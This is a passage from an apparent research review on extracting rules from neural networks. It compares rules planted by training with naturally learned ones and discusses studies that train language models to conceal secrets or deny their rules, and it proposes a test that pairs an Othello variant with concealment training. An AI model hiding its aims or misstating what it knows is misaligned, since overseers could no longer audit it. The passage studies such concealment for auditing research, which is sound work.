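The networks with planted rules are much larger, but the rules tend to be small. Cywiński and colleagues planted a single word, and the most complex trees in *Pando* contain 15 questions in total, compared with the 960 patterns in Othello's rule for legal moves. Success with planted rules suggests that a tool can find a small rule in a very large network. Recovering a whole law from a small network is a different task, and a user of microscope AI would need to do both.

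Planting a rule doesn't reveal the mechanism a network uses either. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that decided more than 95% of new cases correctly, but they don't claim that these models contain anything like a decision tree.

### Does deliberate hiding resemble ordinary difficulty?

Researchers who train models to conceal their rules argue that future AI systems may conceal theirs too. Sheshadri and colleagues think that a model that readily confesses is an unrealistic stand-in for one that hides its aims competently. Finke and colleagues argue that if a few simple questions are enough to get the answer, a method's success is weak evidence that it would work on a more capable model.

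Zhong and colleagues have a different reason for taking their artificial test seriously. They argue that a tool is unlikely to succeed on a real model if it fails on theirs, which follow short rules based on clearly labelled facts. Failures would then be informative even if the test is unrealistic. But this assumes that planting a rule never makes it harder to find, and the results of Wang and colleagues cast doubt on that. Some tools may fail on a planted rule because the training damaged the model, but still work on an undamaged one.

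Casademunt and colleagues are more sceptical of planted rules. They suggest that extra training may store a behaviour in a small, easily detected part of the network, or produce it by a process unlike the one that causes falsehoods in ordinary models. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge the first possibility as a limitation of their own models. The differences Szablewski and colleagues found support this concern, since models with equally strong behaviours should be about equally easy to interpret if the training method didn't matter. However, those differences don't show which method is the most realistic, because a model that is harder to interpret may still be unlike one that acquired the behaviour naturally.

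Several of the methods that worked well on planted secrets also worked on the censored models, which is some evidence that planted secrets can be realistic. The censorship is natural in that nobody created it for an experiment, but the developer still trained the models to suppress certain answers, so both groups of models went through a form of concealment training. The similarity supports using planted secrets to study deliberate hiding, but it does not show how hard it is to extract knowledge that nobody tried to hide.

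Known laws and planted rules seem to be hard to extract for different reasons. OthelloGPT was not trained to hide the board, but researchers at first missed its simple encoding of discs as "mine" and "yours". Its knowledge of the rules may also be spread over hundreds of separate patterns. The secrets in AuditBench and the Qwen3 models, by contrast, are easy to put into words and immediately recognisable. A method that gets a model to say "gold" could therefore be useless for finding a concept that has no name, and a good board probe could be useless on a language model that misrepresents what it knows.

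Researchers could separate the two difficulties by combining a changed-rule game with concealment training. They could train a language model on ordinary text and many games played under a new rule, then confirm that it predicts legal moves. A team that didn't know the rule would try to extract it. The researchers would then train a copy of the model to deny or misstate the rule, check that it still predicts legal moves, and give it to another team. If the first team succeeded and the second failed, concealment would be the likely obstacle. If both failed, the model may represent the rule in a way that is too hard for the available methods to extract, even without concealment.
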